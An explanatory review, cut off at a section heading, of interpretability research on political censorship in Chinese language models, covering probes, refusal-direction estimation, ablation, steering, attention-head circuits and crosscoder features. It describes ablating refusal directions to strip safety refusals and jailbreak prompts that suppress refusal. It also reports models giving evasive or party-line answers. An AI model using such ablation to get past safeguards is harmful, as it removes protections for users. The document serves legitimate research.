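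With shuffled labels, accuracy on unseen prompts fell to chance, as expected. This check used a different split, with six groups that had equal shares of sensitive and control prompts, regardless of topic. The fair comparison is therefore with the probe trained on true labels on the same split, which reached 73 to 100 per cent, still clearly above chance. The low end of that range is odd, because this split should be easier than holding out whole topics, since the probe has usually seen other prompts on the same topic. The range may include weaker layers, whereas the topic-held-out figures cover only the best one.

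Some of the preprint's numbers are inconsistent here too. Its conclusion gives the topic-held-out range as 87.5 to 100 per cent. The preprint lists Qwen3-8B with 40 layers, but Frank's follow-up places layer 17 at 47 per cent of the model's depth, which implies 36. It also lists Qwen3.5-9B with 16 layers but reports layer 24 as that model's best. These discrepancies do not change the accuracies, but they make it hard to say how far through a model recognition happens. The follow-up restates the probe results without independently repeating the experiment, and no other group appears to have replicated it.

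### Politically sensitive or just Chinese

Even a perfect score on held-out topics does not show what the probe has learned to detect. All of the sensitive prompts concern China and none of the controls do, so a probe that had learned only to tell China from everywhere else would pass the test on every held-out topic.

In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, Frank found that the same keyword produced different probe scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt framed it. This is some evidence that the probe responds to more than the presence of a name, but it could still depend heavily on whether the subject is Chinese.

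Harmless questions about China would directly test whether a probe trained on Frank's prompts detects political sensitivity or just China. *Deception Detection in Chinese LLMs*, a project by Zhuang, Reinthal and Fornasiere that began at a hackathon, has a set of questions that could be used for this. It includes 340 sensitive questions, 278 on the same political themes in other countries, such as Russia and Iran, and 40 on uncontroversial Chinese subjects and people, including the Silk Road and the basketball player Yao Ming. If the probe classified the Silk Road as sensitive, it would be detecting China. If it grouped the Silk Road with the controls and Tiananmen with the sensitive prompts, the case for a marker of political sensitivity would be much stronger. Zhuang and colleagues used the questions to test deception probes instead, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge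 Elicitation* likewise covers probes for false statements in a model's answers.

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information it finds, because activations contain many properties that have no effect on a given answer. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out. When Frank ablated the political direction, the tested models' answers changed.

### Models that recognise the subject and do not censor it

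Recognising a sensitive subject is not enough to make a model censor it. Frank's main example is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes separated the sensitive prompts from the controls, but the model refused none of the political prompts in English and one in 16 (6.2 per cent) in Chinese. Frank calls it a clean case of a model that detects political content but never learned to act on it.

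Frank's results do not establish that Yi recognises sensitive prompts without censoring its answers. Frank reports high probe accuracy for Yi but no score on held-out topics, and probes trained on shuffled labels also scored highly on their training prompts. Yi very probably does distinguish the prompts, since every model tested on held-out topics did, but nobody has shown it. Frank also measured only Yi's refusals, so Yi might censor in other ways, as Qwen3.5 does. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which tested four Chinese models, softer forms of avoidance (deflection and heavily qualified help) made up 23 per cent of answers to political requests in Chinese and 2 per cent in English.

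Better evidence comes from the four models whose Chinese answers Frank's human readers labelled, because these also have topic-held-out scores. At their best layers, all four scored between 93.8 and 99.0 per cent. The full set of labels shows how much their answers differed:

| Model | Party-line | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
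| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |

An answer could receive more than one label, so a row can add up to more than 100 per cent. The zeros for refusal are not exact, because Frank's automatic count recorded a few refusals from the DeepSeek and Microsoft models on Chinese prompts.

The activations of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini separate the political prompts about as well as those of Qwen2.5-7B, yet the model rarely gave the party line. Its answers were not especially frank, judging by the evasive label, but that label is the least reliable of the four. GLM-4-9B is the clearer example because its developer is subject to Chinese rules, yet the model still answered most questions accurately.

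One weakness is that the example prompts Frank prints for the internal measurements are in English, while the answers in the table are in Chinese. If the probes were run only on English prompts, the comparison depends on the models recognising the subjects equally well in both languages. The probes could also reach the same accuracy by detecting different properties in different models, perhaps "about China" in Phi-4-mini and something closer to "sensitive" in Qwen. Frank claims only that a linear probe can separate the prompts in all four models, not that the models share a direction. That claim is enough for the main point, because whatever the probe detects in GLM-4-9B does not lead to party-line answers.

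Training to censor may still affect how a model represents these subjects. Frank computed a political direction for each model from the difference between its average activations on sensitive and control prompts, then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the prompts. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen3-8B the resampled directions had a cosine above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 onwards, and the two Qwen3.5 models were similarly stable. The values were 0.58 to 0.83 for the Phi model and 0.55 to 0.80 for GLM-4. Frank takes this to mean that political post-training produces a better-defined signal. But all three stable models come from Alibaba, so the stability could be a feature of the Qwen series unrelated to censorship.

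Refusals also vary by topic within a single model, which differences between companies cannot explain. In the follow-up, Frank gave Qwen3-8B eight prompts on each of 15 political topics. The model refused all eight on Tiananmen and only one of the other 112, which was about Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement. A panel of three judge models labelled every answer on Hong Kong, the Cultural Revolution, the origins of Covid-19, the South China Sea and the one-child policy as factual. Frank checked the panel's refusal labels against human readers, but not its labels for factual answers. If the probe results carry over to these topics, Qwen3-8B recognises questions about both Hong Kong and Tiananmen as sensitive but refuses only those about Tiananmen.

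## Whether political refusal has its own direction

Research on political refusal builds on an earlier finding about safety refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that each of 13 open-weight chat models, six of them Chinese, has one direction in its activations that controls whether it declines a harmful request. The researchers ablated this direction by subtracting from every activation the part that lies along it. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then complied far more often. When the researchers instead added the direction to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

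The harmful instructions came from standard collections of dangerous or malicious requests, so these experiments don't show how a model refuses a question about Tiananmen. It might use the same direction, a different one, or several. If political refusals and safety refusals depend on one direction, ablating it to remove political censorship also removes the model's refusal to help build a bomb. To compare the two, researchers need to estimate a direction for each, and the result depends on how they do it.

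### Ways to estimate a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. If *a* is the average activation over one group of prompts and *b* the average over another, the direction is

*r* = *a* − *b*

Suppose activations have only two entries. Two harmful prompts give (7, 4) and (5, 6), which average to (6, 5). Four harmless prompts give (5, 3), (5, 1), (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), which average to (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (4, 3). This has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).

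Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They calculated the difference between the two sets' average activations at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. They used separate prompts to pick the candidate that best removed refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, while changing little else. This selection ties the direction to refusal, since the averages alone only separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They still caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

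Cyberey and Evans group the prompts by the model's behaviour instead of their content. Each prompt *x* gets a refusal score

*s*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*t* | *x*) *f*(*t*)

The sum runs over possible openings *t* of the answer, and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. The function *f* is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 when the opening is unclear. A model that refuses with probability 0.7, complies with probability 0.2 and gives an unclear opening with probability 0.1 scores 0.5. Cyberey and Evans look at several tokens because the first may not show whether the model is refusing. For example, "I'm sorry" and "I'm happy to help" both start with "I'm".

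Prompts with scores above a threshold form the refused group, and those below its negative form the complied group. The prompts in between supply the neutral reference activation *h₀*. For the refused group, the weighted average distance from that reference is

*u* = Σ *s*(*x*) (*h*(*x*) − *h₀*) / Σ *s*(*x*)

The same formula for the complied group gives *u*′, and the direction is

*v* = *u* / |*u*| − *u*′ / |*u*′|

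The weights give firm refusals more influence. If the two refused prompts in the example scored 1 and 0.5, their average would move from (6, 5) to about (6.33, 4.67), closer to the firmer refusal. The reference point *h₀* matters only because the method scales *u* and *u*′ to length 1 before subtracting. Without that scaling, *h₀* would cancel out, leaving an ordinary difference of weighted means. Cyberey and Evans choose a layer by checking how closely the prompts' positions along *v* follow their refusal scores, leaving out the last fifth of the layers.

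Their scoring function searches for set phrases, so it misses party-line answers. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, use a judge model instead. They cite an answer from a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters that praised China's "healthy, positive" internet and its lively public discourse without any apology or refusal phrase. For each prompt they sample several answers, and the judge gives each one a label *z* between −1 (not a refusal) and 1 (a refusal). The prompt's score is

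*c*(*x*) = Σ *w* *z*

Each weight *w* is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens, and the weights add up to 1. For example, a refusal weighted 0.6 and an open answer weighted 0.4 give a score of 0.2. The judge counts party-line answers as refusals, so the resulting direction covers more than outright refusal.

García-Ferrero and colleagues also correct for variation that has nothing to do with refusal. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations in the compliant group, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together, their ridge version is

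*v* = (*C* + λ*I*)⁻¹ (*a* − *b*)

scaled to length 1. In the example, the harmless activations have a variance of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second, with no covariance between them. With λ = 1, the difference (4, 3) becomes (4/10, 3/2), or about (0.26, 0.97) after scaling. The direction now depends mostly on the second entry. Although the first entry differs more between the groups, it also varies widely among harmless prompts, so a high value there is weak evidence of refusal. The λ term is also necessary for the calculation to work. With a few hundred compliant prompts and activations a few thousand entries long, *C* has no inverse on its own. A final version combines this correction with the weighted averages of Cyberey and Evans.

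Frank uses plain differences of means for both the political and the safety direction. Before ablating the political direction, Frank also removes the parts of it that overlap with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety:

*v*′ = *v* − *A*(*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*

The columns of *A* describe typical activations for those five subjects. A direction cleaned in this way would be almost perpendicular to the safety activations by construction, so comparing it with a safety direction would not show whether political refusal has its own direction. Frank's comparison seems to use uncleaned directions, since one cosine reaches 0.93.

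The choice of groups matters at least as much as the formula:

| Direction | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful instructions | Harmless instructions |
| Cyberey and Evans, instruction models | Harmful or harmless prompts the model refuses | Harmful or harmless prompts it complies with |
| García-Ferrero and colleagues, China set | 579 sensitive prompts on Chinese politics | 562 general queries about China |
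| Frank, political | 24 sensitive prompts, however the model answers | 24 parallel prompts about other countries |
| Frank, safety | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |

García-Ferrero and colleagues compare two sets of questions about China, so their direction can't simply separate China from everywhere else. Frank's political direction might do that, and so might the probes trained on the same prompts. Frank's direction also doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

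### The angle between the political and safety directions

For two directions *v* and *r*, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (*v* · *r*) / (|*v*| |*r*|)

Frank calculated it at several depths in five models, using 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for the safety direction:

| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
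| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| 32–36 | – | – | – | −0.02 | −0.06 |

In every model except GLM-4, the two directions are close to perpendicular. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. Ablating one direction would leave 99.9 per cent of the other's length, so an edit aimed at one would have little direct effect on the other. At a cosine of 0.93, the angle is about 22 degrees, and ablating one direction would leave only 37 per cent of the other's length.

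A cosine of 0.05 is larger than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. But estimating the directions from limited sets of prompts adds a larger error. When Frank resampled the prompts for Qwen3-8B at layer 18, 95 per cent of the cosines fell between −0.07 and 0.11. That range includes zero and a slight overlap, but nothing close to the overlap in GLM-4, at least for prompts of this kind.

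The high GLM-4 values depend on which political prompts Frank used. The table's political direction comes from 24 prompts on six topics. With 24 prompts on eight topics, at varying levels of hostility, the cosine at layer 6 fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Frank suggests that GLM-4 may reuse its safety machinery for a narrow set of political topics. This is possible, but GLM-4 is an unlikely place to find such reuse, because its Chinese answers were mostly accurate, which leaves little censorship to explain, and its political direction was unstable under resampling. At such an early layer, the two directions might both reflect an accidental difference in wording or format between the test prompts and their controls.

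### How many prompts, and which ones

Frank first estimated the safety direction from only eight pairs of prompts, which gave very different results from the later estimate with 120 pairs. For Yi, the cosine between the political and safety directions fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The higher value would have suggested that Yi handles politics and harm in nearly the same way, even though it almost never refuses political prompts.

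To see how the number of pairs affects the estimate, Frank drew random subsets of different sizes from the larger set and measured how widely the cosines spread:

| Model | Cosine with the first 8 pairs | Cosine with 120 pairs | Width of interval, 8 pairs | Width of interval, 90 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14 to 0.45, by layer | at most 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
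| GLM-4-9B | −0.11 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Frank concludes that the early results were noise and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. More pairs clearly help, but the table suggests that sample size is only part of the problem. Random sets of eight pairs gave Yi cosines within a range of 0.10, which is far too narrow to explain the drop from 0.83 to 0.06, unless the spread was much greater at the layer where Frank first measured it. The changes in the other two models are also larger than their intervals. The original eight pairs therefore probably differed in kind from the later 120. They covered only cybersecurity, violence and social engineering, whereas the larger set added fraud, drugs, misinformation and 60 items from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

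The GLM-4 result fits this explanation. Frank used 24 political prompts each time, and changing which ones moved the cosine from 0.93 to 0.16. A large set of similar prompts could give a precise estimate of the wrong direction.

Adding safety prompts also can't remove errors in the political direction, which still rested on 24 pairs. This is likely one reason the intervals narrowed less than expected. Random error normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from eight safety pairs to 90 should have narrowed the intervals by about 70 per cent, but across the five models they narrowed by 21 to 53 per cent. The remaining error probably matters little for Qwen3-8B, whose political direction is stable. Phi-4-mini's is less stable, and noise may have pulled its cosines towards zero, but they are so small that even doubling them would leave the safety and political directions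 nearly perpendicular.

### A direction from one model in another

If Chinese models shared a mechanism for political refusal, a direction from one might work in another. Frank tested this by ablating Qwen3-8B's political direction in GLM-4, since both models' activations have 4,096 entries. GLM-4 refused four of 48 prompts instead of five. The cosine between the two models' political directions was 0.004. Frank could not run this test on the DeepSeek and Phi models because their activations have 3,584 and 3,072 entries.

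Because the direction did not transfer, anyone who wants to change political refusals in a new model has to estimate it again. The failed transfer is only weak evidence that the two models work differently. Alibaba and Zhipu trained their models separately, so the 500th entry of an activation in one has no particular connection to the 500th entry in the other. Even if both models handled political questions identically, the matching directions would probably look unrelated, and a cosine of 0.004 is what two random directions would give. A direction for a harmless property, such as whether a text is in French, would probably fail to transfer too, but Frank does not report such a control. GLM-4 also refused so few prompts that even a perfect transfer could have removed only five refusals.

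A better pair would be Qwen2.5-7B and the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen2.5-series model on R1's output. The two have the same number of layers and share some of their training, so their activations are more likely to correspond. A direction that worked in one and failed in the other would be better evidence that DeepSeek's training had changed the mechanism.

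### Separate directions, one refusal

Frank's cosines compare how models represent two kinds of prompt, so they don't directly measure whether the models refuse those prompts in different ways. Questions about Chinese politics and requests for help with fraud have little in common, so it isn't surprising that models represent them along different directions. A model could still recognise them separately and then refuse both by the same means.

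Research on safety refusals suggests that recognition and refusal are separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction token and another for refusal in the template that follows. Some prompts designed to get around safety training suppressed refusal but left the representation of harm in place. If political refusal works similarly, a model might have separate directions for harm and political sensitivity but a shared one for refusal. Frank's safety direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts, could contain both harm and refusal.

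In Qwen3-8B, ablating the safety direction reduces political censorship, even though the political and safety directions are almost perpendicular. Frank's report that it removes the censorship overstates the effect, because 35 per cent of the 48 answers, across several strengths of ablation, were still refusals and 23 per cent were evasive. General damage is unlikely to explain the change, since ablating unrelated directions, such as one for sentiment, moved the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points. Because the political and safety directions barely overlap, the safety direction probably affects political answers through a later stage of the model that both kinds of refusal use. Frank treats this as a hypothesis and reports no such interaction in the DeepSeek and Phi models.

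García-Ferrero and colleagues found the opposite in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, where steering against political refusal left safety refusals largely intact. Both results could hold if separate signals for harm and political sensitivity feed a common refusal stage. Weakening the political signal would then affect only political answers, while interfering with the common stage would affect both political and safety refusals. But the results come from different models and different ways of estimating a direction, so they only make this arrangement plausible.

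Recent work on other kinds of refusal also shows why a small cosine between directions can't establish whether political refusal has its own direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treated it as human, but not political censorship. The cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along almost any of them made the models refuse nearly every prompt, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. One direction produced moral judgements, for example, and another produced terse expressions of confusion.

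Comparing those cosines with Frank's 0.05 doesn't show that political refusal is unusually separate, because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as their second group, and this alone creates overlap. If three averages are equally far apart, the lines from one of them to the other two form a 60-degree angle, whose cosine is 0.5 whatever the prompts are about. Frank's political and safety directions use different controls, so they don't have this built-in overlap.

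Joad and colleagues got different results from ablation than from steering. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14 per cent of refusals into answers, while removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal turned 81 per cent. The difference was smaller in the two other models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, removing one of the 11 turned 73.5 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the mixture. Apparently, any of several directions can cause a refusal, and removing just one often leaves others in place. This complicates Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls refusal, although Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each type, a quarter of the number Arditi and colleagues used.

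According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by searching for refusal directions with an optimisation method. They found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. With two basic directions *v₁* and *v₂*, a cone contains every combination

α*v₁* + β*v₂*, with α and β zero or positive

Two directions in the same cone can be perpendicular, in which case their cosine is zero. A cosine near zero between two directions therefore does not rule out a larger shared refusal space. To test for such a space, researchers would have to compare whole sets of directions for political and safety refusals.

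Researchers would also need political prompts whose subject doesn't predict whether the model refuses. These are hard to find for a model like Qwen3-8B. It refused little besides Tiananmen questions in Frank's follow-up, so a direction computed from its refused and answered questions would mostly separate Tiananmen from other topics. Asking one question many times and sorting the answers wouldn't help, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same each time. A better set would contain many wordings of the same question, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers. With a similar set of borderline harmful requests, researchers could estimate both refusal directions in one model, ablate each in turn and check whether the other kind of refusal remains.

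## From recognition to answer: the layers and components involved

Probes can identify the subject of a political question by about layer 12 of a model, and the layers between there and the output turn that recognition into a refusal or a party-line answer. Each layer has two parts. The attention part contains several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other part, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. Both parts add their outputs to the token's activation. The final activation is therefore a sum of contributions, so researchers can remove or swap one of them and let the rest of the model run as usual.

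### Reading the answer before the last layer

A model's final step turns its last activation into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there. Frank used it on Qwen3-8B with 120 political prompts. Refusal words first appeared at layer 24, for 7 per cent of the prompts. At the last two layers, 34 and 35, they appeared for 17 per cent. The first sign of a refusal therefore comes about a dozen layers after recognition.

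s314's blog post *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* gives a more detailed account of Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that repeats the party line instead of refusing. According to the post, layers 11 to 20 compute a three-dimensional signal, which can be described with three numbers. Layers 20 to 31 then settle how the model will respond, and this decision appears in Chinese tokens before it appears in English. This order is plausible and roughly matches Qwen3-8B, where the wording of a refusal also emerges late.

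The details deserve caution. s314 said on the forum Hacker News that it took several prompts to turn the raw experimental results into the post, so a language model wrote at least some of the text and may have added interpretations such as the word "verdict". The Chinese tokens also may not be specific to political topics, since a model trained on a lot of Chinese text might pass through Chinese words on its way to an English answer about anything. Testing it on harmless questions would show whether it does.

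Like a probe, the logit lens only reads activations. To show that the three-dimensional signal affects the model's answers, an experimenter would have to remove it in layers 11 to 20 and see the answers change, then remove three unrelated directions instead and see the answers stay the same.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Frank's follow-up intervenes on individual attention heads. It proposes a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. One head in the middle layers, the gate, starts the move towards refusal, and later heads, the amplifiers, strengthen it. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, the proposed gate is head 17 of layer 17, and the amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23.

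The search begins with direct logit attribution, which measures how far each head pushes the next token towards a refusal. A model scores each token *t* by taking the dot product of the final activation, suitably rescaled, with a stored vector *u*(*t*). For each pair of prompts, Frank defines

*d* = (average of *u*(*r*) over refusal tokens *r*) − *u*(*a*)

where *a* is the first meaningful token of the model's answer to the control prompt. The dot product of a head's rescaled output with *d* is its direct push towards refusal, and the measure is the difference between this push on the sensitive prompt and on the control.

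By this measure, the gate accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total and ranks between 277th and 314th, depending on the exact definition. But direct attribution misses any influence that a head has through later components, which is mainly how a trigger would work.

To look for indirect influence, Frank swaps a head's activations between the two prompts of a pair. For the pair about Tiananmen Square and the Berlin Wall, the model first writes the beginning of an answer to the Berlin question, and this text stays fixed. Let ℓ be the text's average negative log-likelihood per token, which is higher when the model considers the text less likely. If *s* is the sensitive prompt and *c* the control, the gap between them is

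*G* = ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*c*)

Two swaps then test each head:

- Necessity: *N* = ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*s*, with the head's activations from *c*)
- Sufficiency: *S* = ℓ(*c*, with the head's activations from *s*) − ℓ(*c*)

Suppose the Berlin text scores 1 after the Berlin question and 3 after the Tiananmen question, a gap of 2. If replacing one head's activations in the Tiananmen run with those from the Berlin run lowers the score to 2.98, the head's necessity is 0.02, or 1 per cent of the gap. If the opposite swap raises the Berlin score to 1.01, the head's sufficiency is 0.01. A head with both properties is a candidate trigger, while one with necessity but little sufficiency is a candidate amplifier.

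Head 17 of layer 17 had the strongest combination of the two among the ten heads Frank tested this way. Its necessity was only 1.1 per cent of the gap, but this is probably not noise, because none of 10,000 random reassignments of the effects' signs produced as strong a combination. Frank did not run the swap test on the other 1,142 heads, so one of them could be a stronger trigger.

A bigger problem is that the gap may not measure censorship. A model is unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with text about the Berlin Wall, whether or not it censors anything. A head that only carried the subject of the question forward could therefore look both necessary and sufficient. Scoring a frank answer to the Tiananmen question, with and without the swap, would be a better test of censorship.

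The averages also include many prompts that Qwen3-8B does not refuse. An automatic count found nine refusals among its 120 ordinary answers, while one human reader counted 22 and another counted 44.

### Does the gate control the answer?

If later heads depend on the gate, removing it should weaken their push towards refusal. Frank set the Qwen gate's output to zero and recalculated the direct attribution of six later heads. Attribution fell for five heads, though for two of them the fall barely exceeded the margin of error. It rose for the sixth, offsetting nearly a third of the combined fall. In a check on 20 pairs, Frank also removed ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time. Removing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5 per cent, compared with an average of 3.9 per cent and a maximum of 7.7 per cent for the random heads. The gate therefore influences later heads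 more than the random heads do, but they have some influence too.

Frank ran the same analysis on Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, apparently with harmful requests instead of political questions. When the gate was removed, two of three later heads weakened in Gemma and three of five in Phi. But the head in Phi that Frank calls the top amplifier pushed harder towards refusal, contrary to what its name implies.

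For evidence about actual refusals, Frank altered different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and had human readers label its answers to harmful requests:

| Heads altered | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

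Control over refusal in Phi is evidently spread across layers, and no single head controls it alone. In Gemma, altering a set of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. Neither experiment tested the Qwen gate, so the link between head 17 of layer 17 and a refusal about Tiananmen remains unproven.

The Phi experiment also gives a reason to read the answers rather than rely on internal measurements alone. Across 96 answers, refusal had a correlation of 0.43 with the change in activations along a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts. Once Frank removed the average differences between the groups of altered heads, the correlation fell to −0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.38 to 0.22. The measure could distinguish strong interventions from weak ones but could not predict which requests the model would refuse under a given intervention.

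Attention heads are only part of the route. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs accounted for about 23 per cent of the direct attribution on varied political prompts and about 61 per cent on prompts about a single topic. When Frank swapped the activations of the most influential MLP layers, an internal score changed by 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. Some difference is expected because an MLP layer is much larger than one head. Still, the named heads account for a minor part of the process, and Frank has not broken the MLPs down into smaller components.

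Changing the whole activation has a much clearer effect on political answers. Frank subtracted the political direction from Qwen3-8B's activations at increasing strength, and the model went from refusing all eight Tiananmen prompts to refusing none. Adding the direction made the model refuse many of the matched questions about other countries. At the highest strength, it refused three-quarters of the counterparts to the Xinjiang questions and half of the counterparts to the questions about China's internet controls. It gave party-line answers to the counterparts to the Hong Kong and Falun Gong questions instead of refusing them.

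A judge model assigned these labels, with eight prompts per topic, but the pattern suggests that one signal of political sensitivity can lead to different responses, depending partly on something else about the question.

### A feature for alignment with the Communist Party

All of these experiments start from prompts that a researcher has already sorted into sensitive and harmless. A crosscoder compares two models without such labels. It is a separate network, trained on the activations that both models produce as they read the same text. For each piece of text it computes a list of feature values *f*, nearly all of them zero, and uses them to reconstruct both sets of activations:

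*a₁* ≈ Σ *fᵢ* *vᵢ*  and  *a₂* ≈ Σ *fᵢ* *wᵢ*

Here *a₁* and *a₂* are the activations of the two models. Both sums use the same feature value *fᵢ*, but each model has its own direction for it, *vᵢ* in one and *wᵢ* in the other. For example, a feature that responds to legal language can have unrelated directions in the two models. Sharing feature values instead of directions avoids the problem that a direction estimated in Qwen3-8B has no particular meaning in GLM-4.

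The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations as accurately as possible. This favours shared features, because each one reduces the error for both models, and features found in only one model tend to get lost. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore reserves some features for each model alone. With 5 per cent of features reserved, a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced a Qwen-specific feature that the paper labels "CCP alignment".

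The crosscoder learned this feature without a list of Chinese topics, but the researchers were looking for something like it because the work of Rager and colleagues had led them to expect ideological features. A language model described each feature based on the text that activated it most, and the researchers picked out descriptions that sounded concerning. They had not expected to find a feature that made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text. Most features specific to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the method is better at suggesting candidates than at confirming them.

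To confirm what the Party feature represents, the researchers steered Qwen3-8B along the feature's direction. Without steering, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen. Turning the feature up produced something close to propaganda, while turning it down produced a more truthful answer. Claude Opus 4.1 graded answers to 30 prompts at several steering strengths. Agreement with the Party's positions rose and fell with the feature, and the answers stayed coherent. Turning the feature up also made the model mention the Party in answers about other countries, which suggests that the feature does not represent propaganda in general.

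*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports five training runs with different random starting points and different shares of reserved features. The broad feature appeared in all five. Narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the defence of Chinese lending abroad appeared in only some runs. An ordinary crosscoder, which has no reserved features, learned one version of the broad feature that was less specific to Qwen.

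A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a Party feature that worked the same way in the DeepSeek model. This result is only partly independent of the first, because DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen3-8B model on R1's output. The feature could come from Alibaba's pretraining, from DeepSeek's post-training, or from both. The paper makes no claim about where its features come from. It claims only that Llama has no matching direction, not that Llama lacks the concept of Party alignment.

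Turning up the Party feature moved Qwen3-8B from refusing to giving the party line. If the feature measured readiness to refuse, the refusals should have become firmer. It seems instead to affect which position the model takes, with a refusal about Tiananmen falling somewhere between the truthful answer and the official one. Adding Frank's political direction produced refusals on some topics and party-line answers on others, so it is probably not the same direction as the Party feature. Both come from Qwen3-8B, so the angle between them would be easy to measure. It would be more informative to remove the Party feature and check whether the proposed gate and amplifiers still behave differently on sensitive prompts.

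### Middle layers and deep layers

Frank's earlier ablations changed political answers most at about 40 to 65 per cent of a model's depth, but García-Ferrero and colleagues found refusal signals concentrated in deeper layers. Both results can hold, because the layer where a signal is strongest can differ from the layer where removing it has the most effect.

An ablation at a single layer has to come after the model has formed the signal and before later components have used it. If it comes too early, there is little to remove. If it comes too late, the heads that respond to the signal have already added their own contributions. In Qwen3-8B the proposed gate lies at 47 per cent of the depth and the amplifiers at 61 to 64 per cent, which fits the range where ablation works best. (The match is not independent confirmation, since both findings come from Frank.)

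Activations tend to grow as each layer adds to them, so measurements along almost any direction can be larger near the end. In Frank's figures for Qwen3-8B, the average score along the political direction for sensitive prompts peaks at about 142 at layer 35, the last. But harmless prompts also score about 110 there, compared with only about 7 at layer 17 in a small pilot. Most of the increase therefore has nothing to do with political sensitivity. A fair comparison between layers has to measure the gap between the two groups relative to the variation within each.

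The studies also measure different things. Frank's direction tracks a prompt's subject, which a model can recognise in its early layers, while García-Ferrero and colleagues' direction tracks the model's answer. Signs of that answer should be clearest in the last layers, where the model prepares its first words. A strong signal there may reflect a decision already made in earlier layers.

Model size could also matter, because the relevant layers may lie deeper in larger models, and the model that García-Ferrero and colleagues used is about ten times the size of Qwen3-8B. To separate these explanations, researchers could estimate both directions in one model, ablate each direction at one layer at a time, and plot how the model's answers change. If ablating the political direction worked best in the middle layers and ablating the refusal direction worked best in later ones, the two studies would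 be describing successive steps.

### Whether the circuit carries over to larger models

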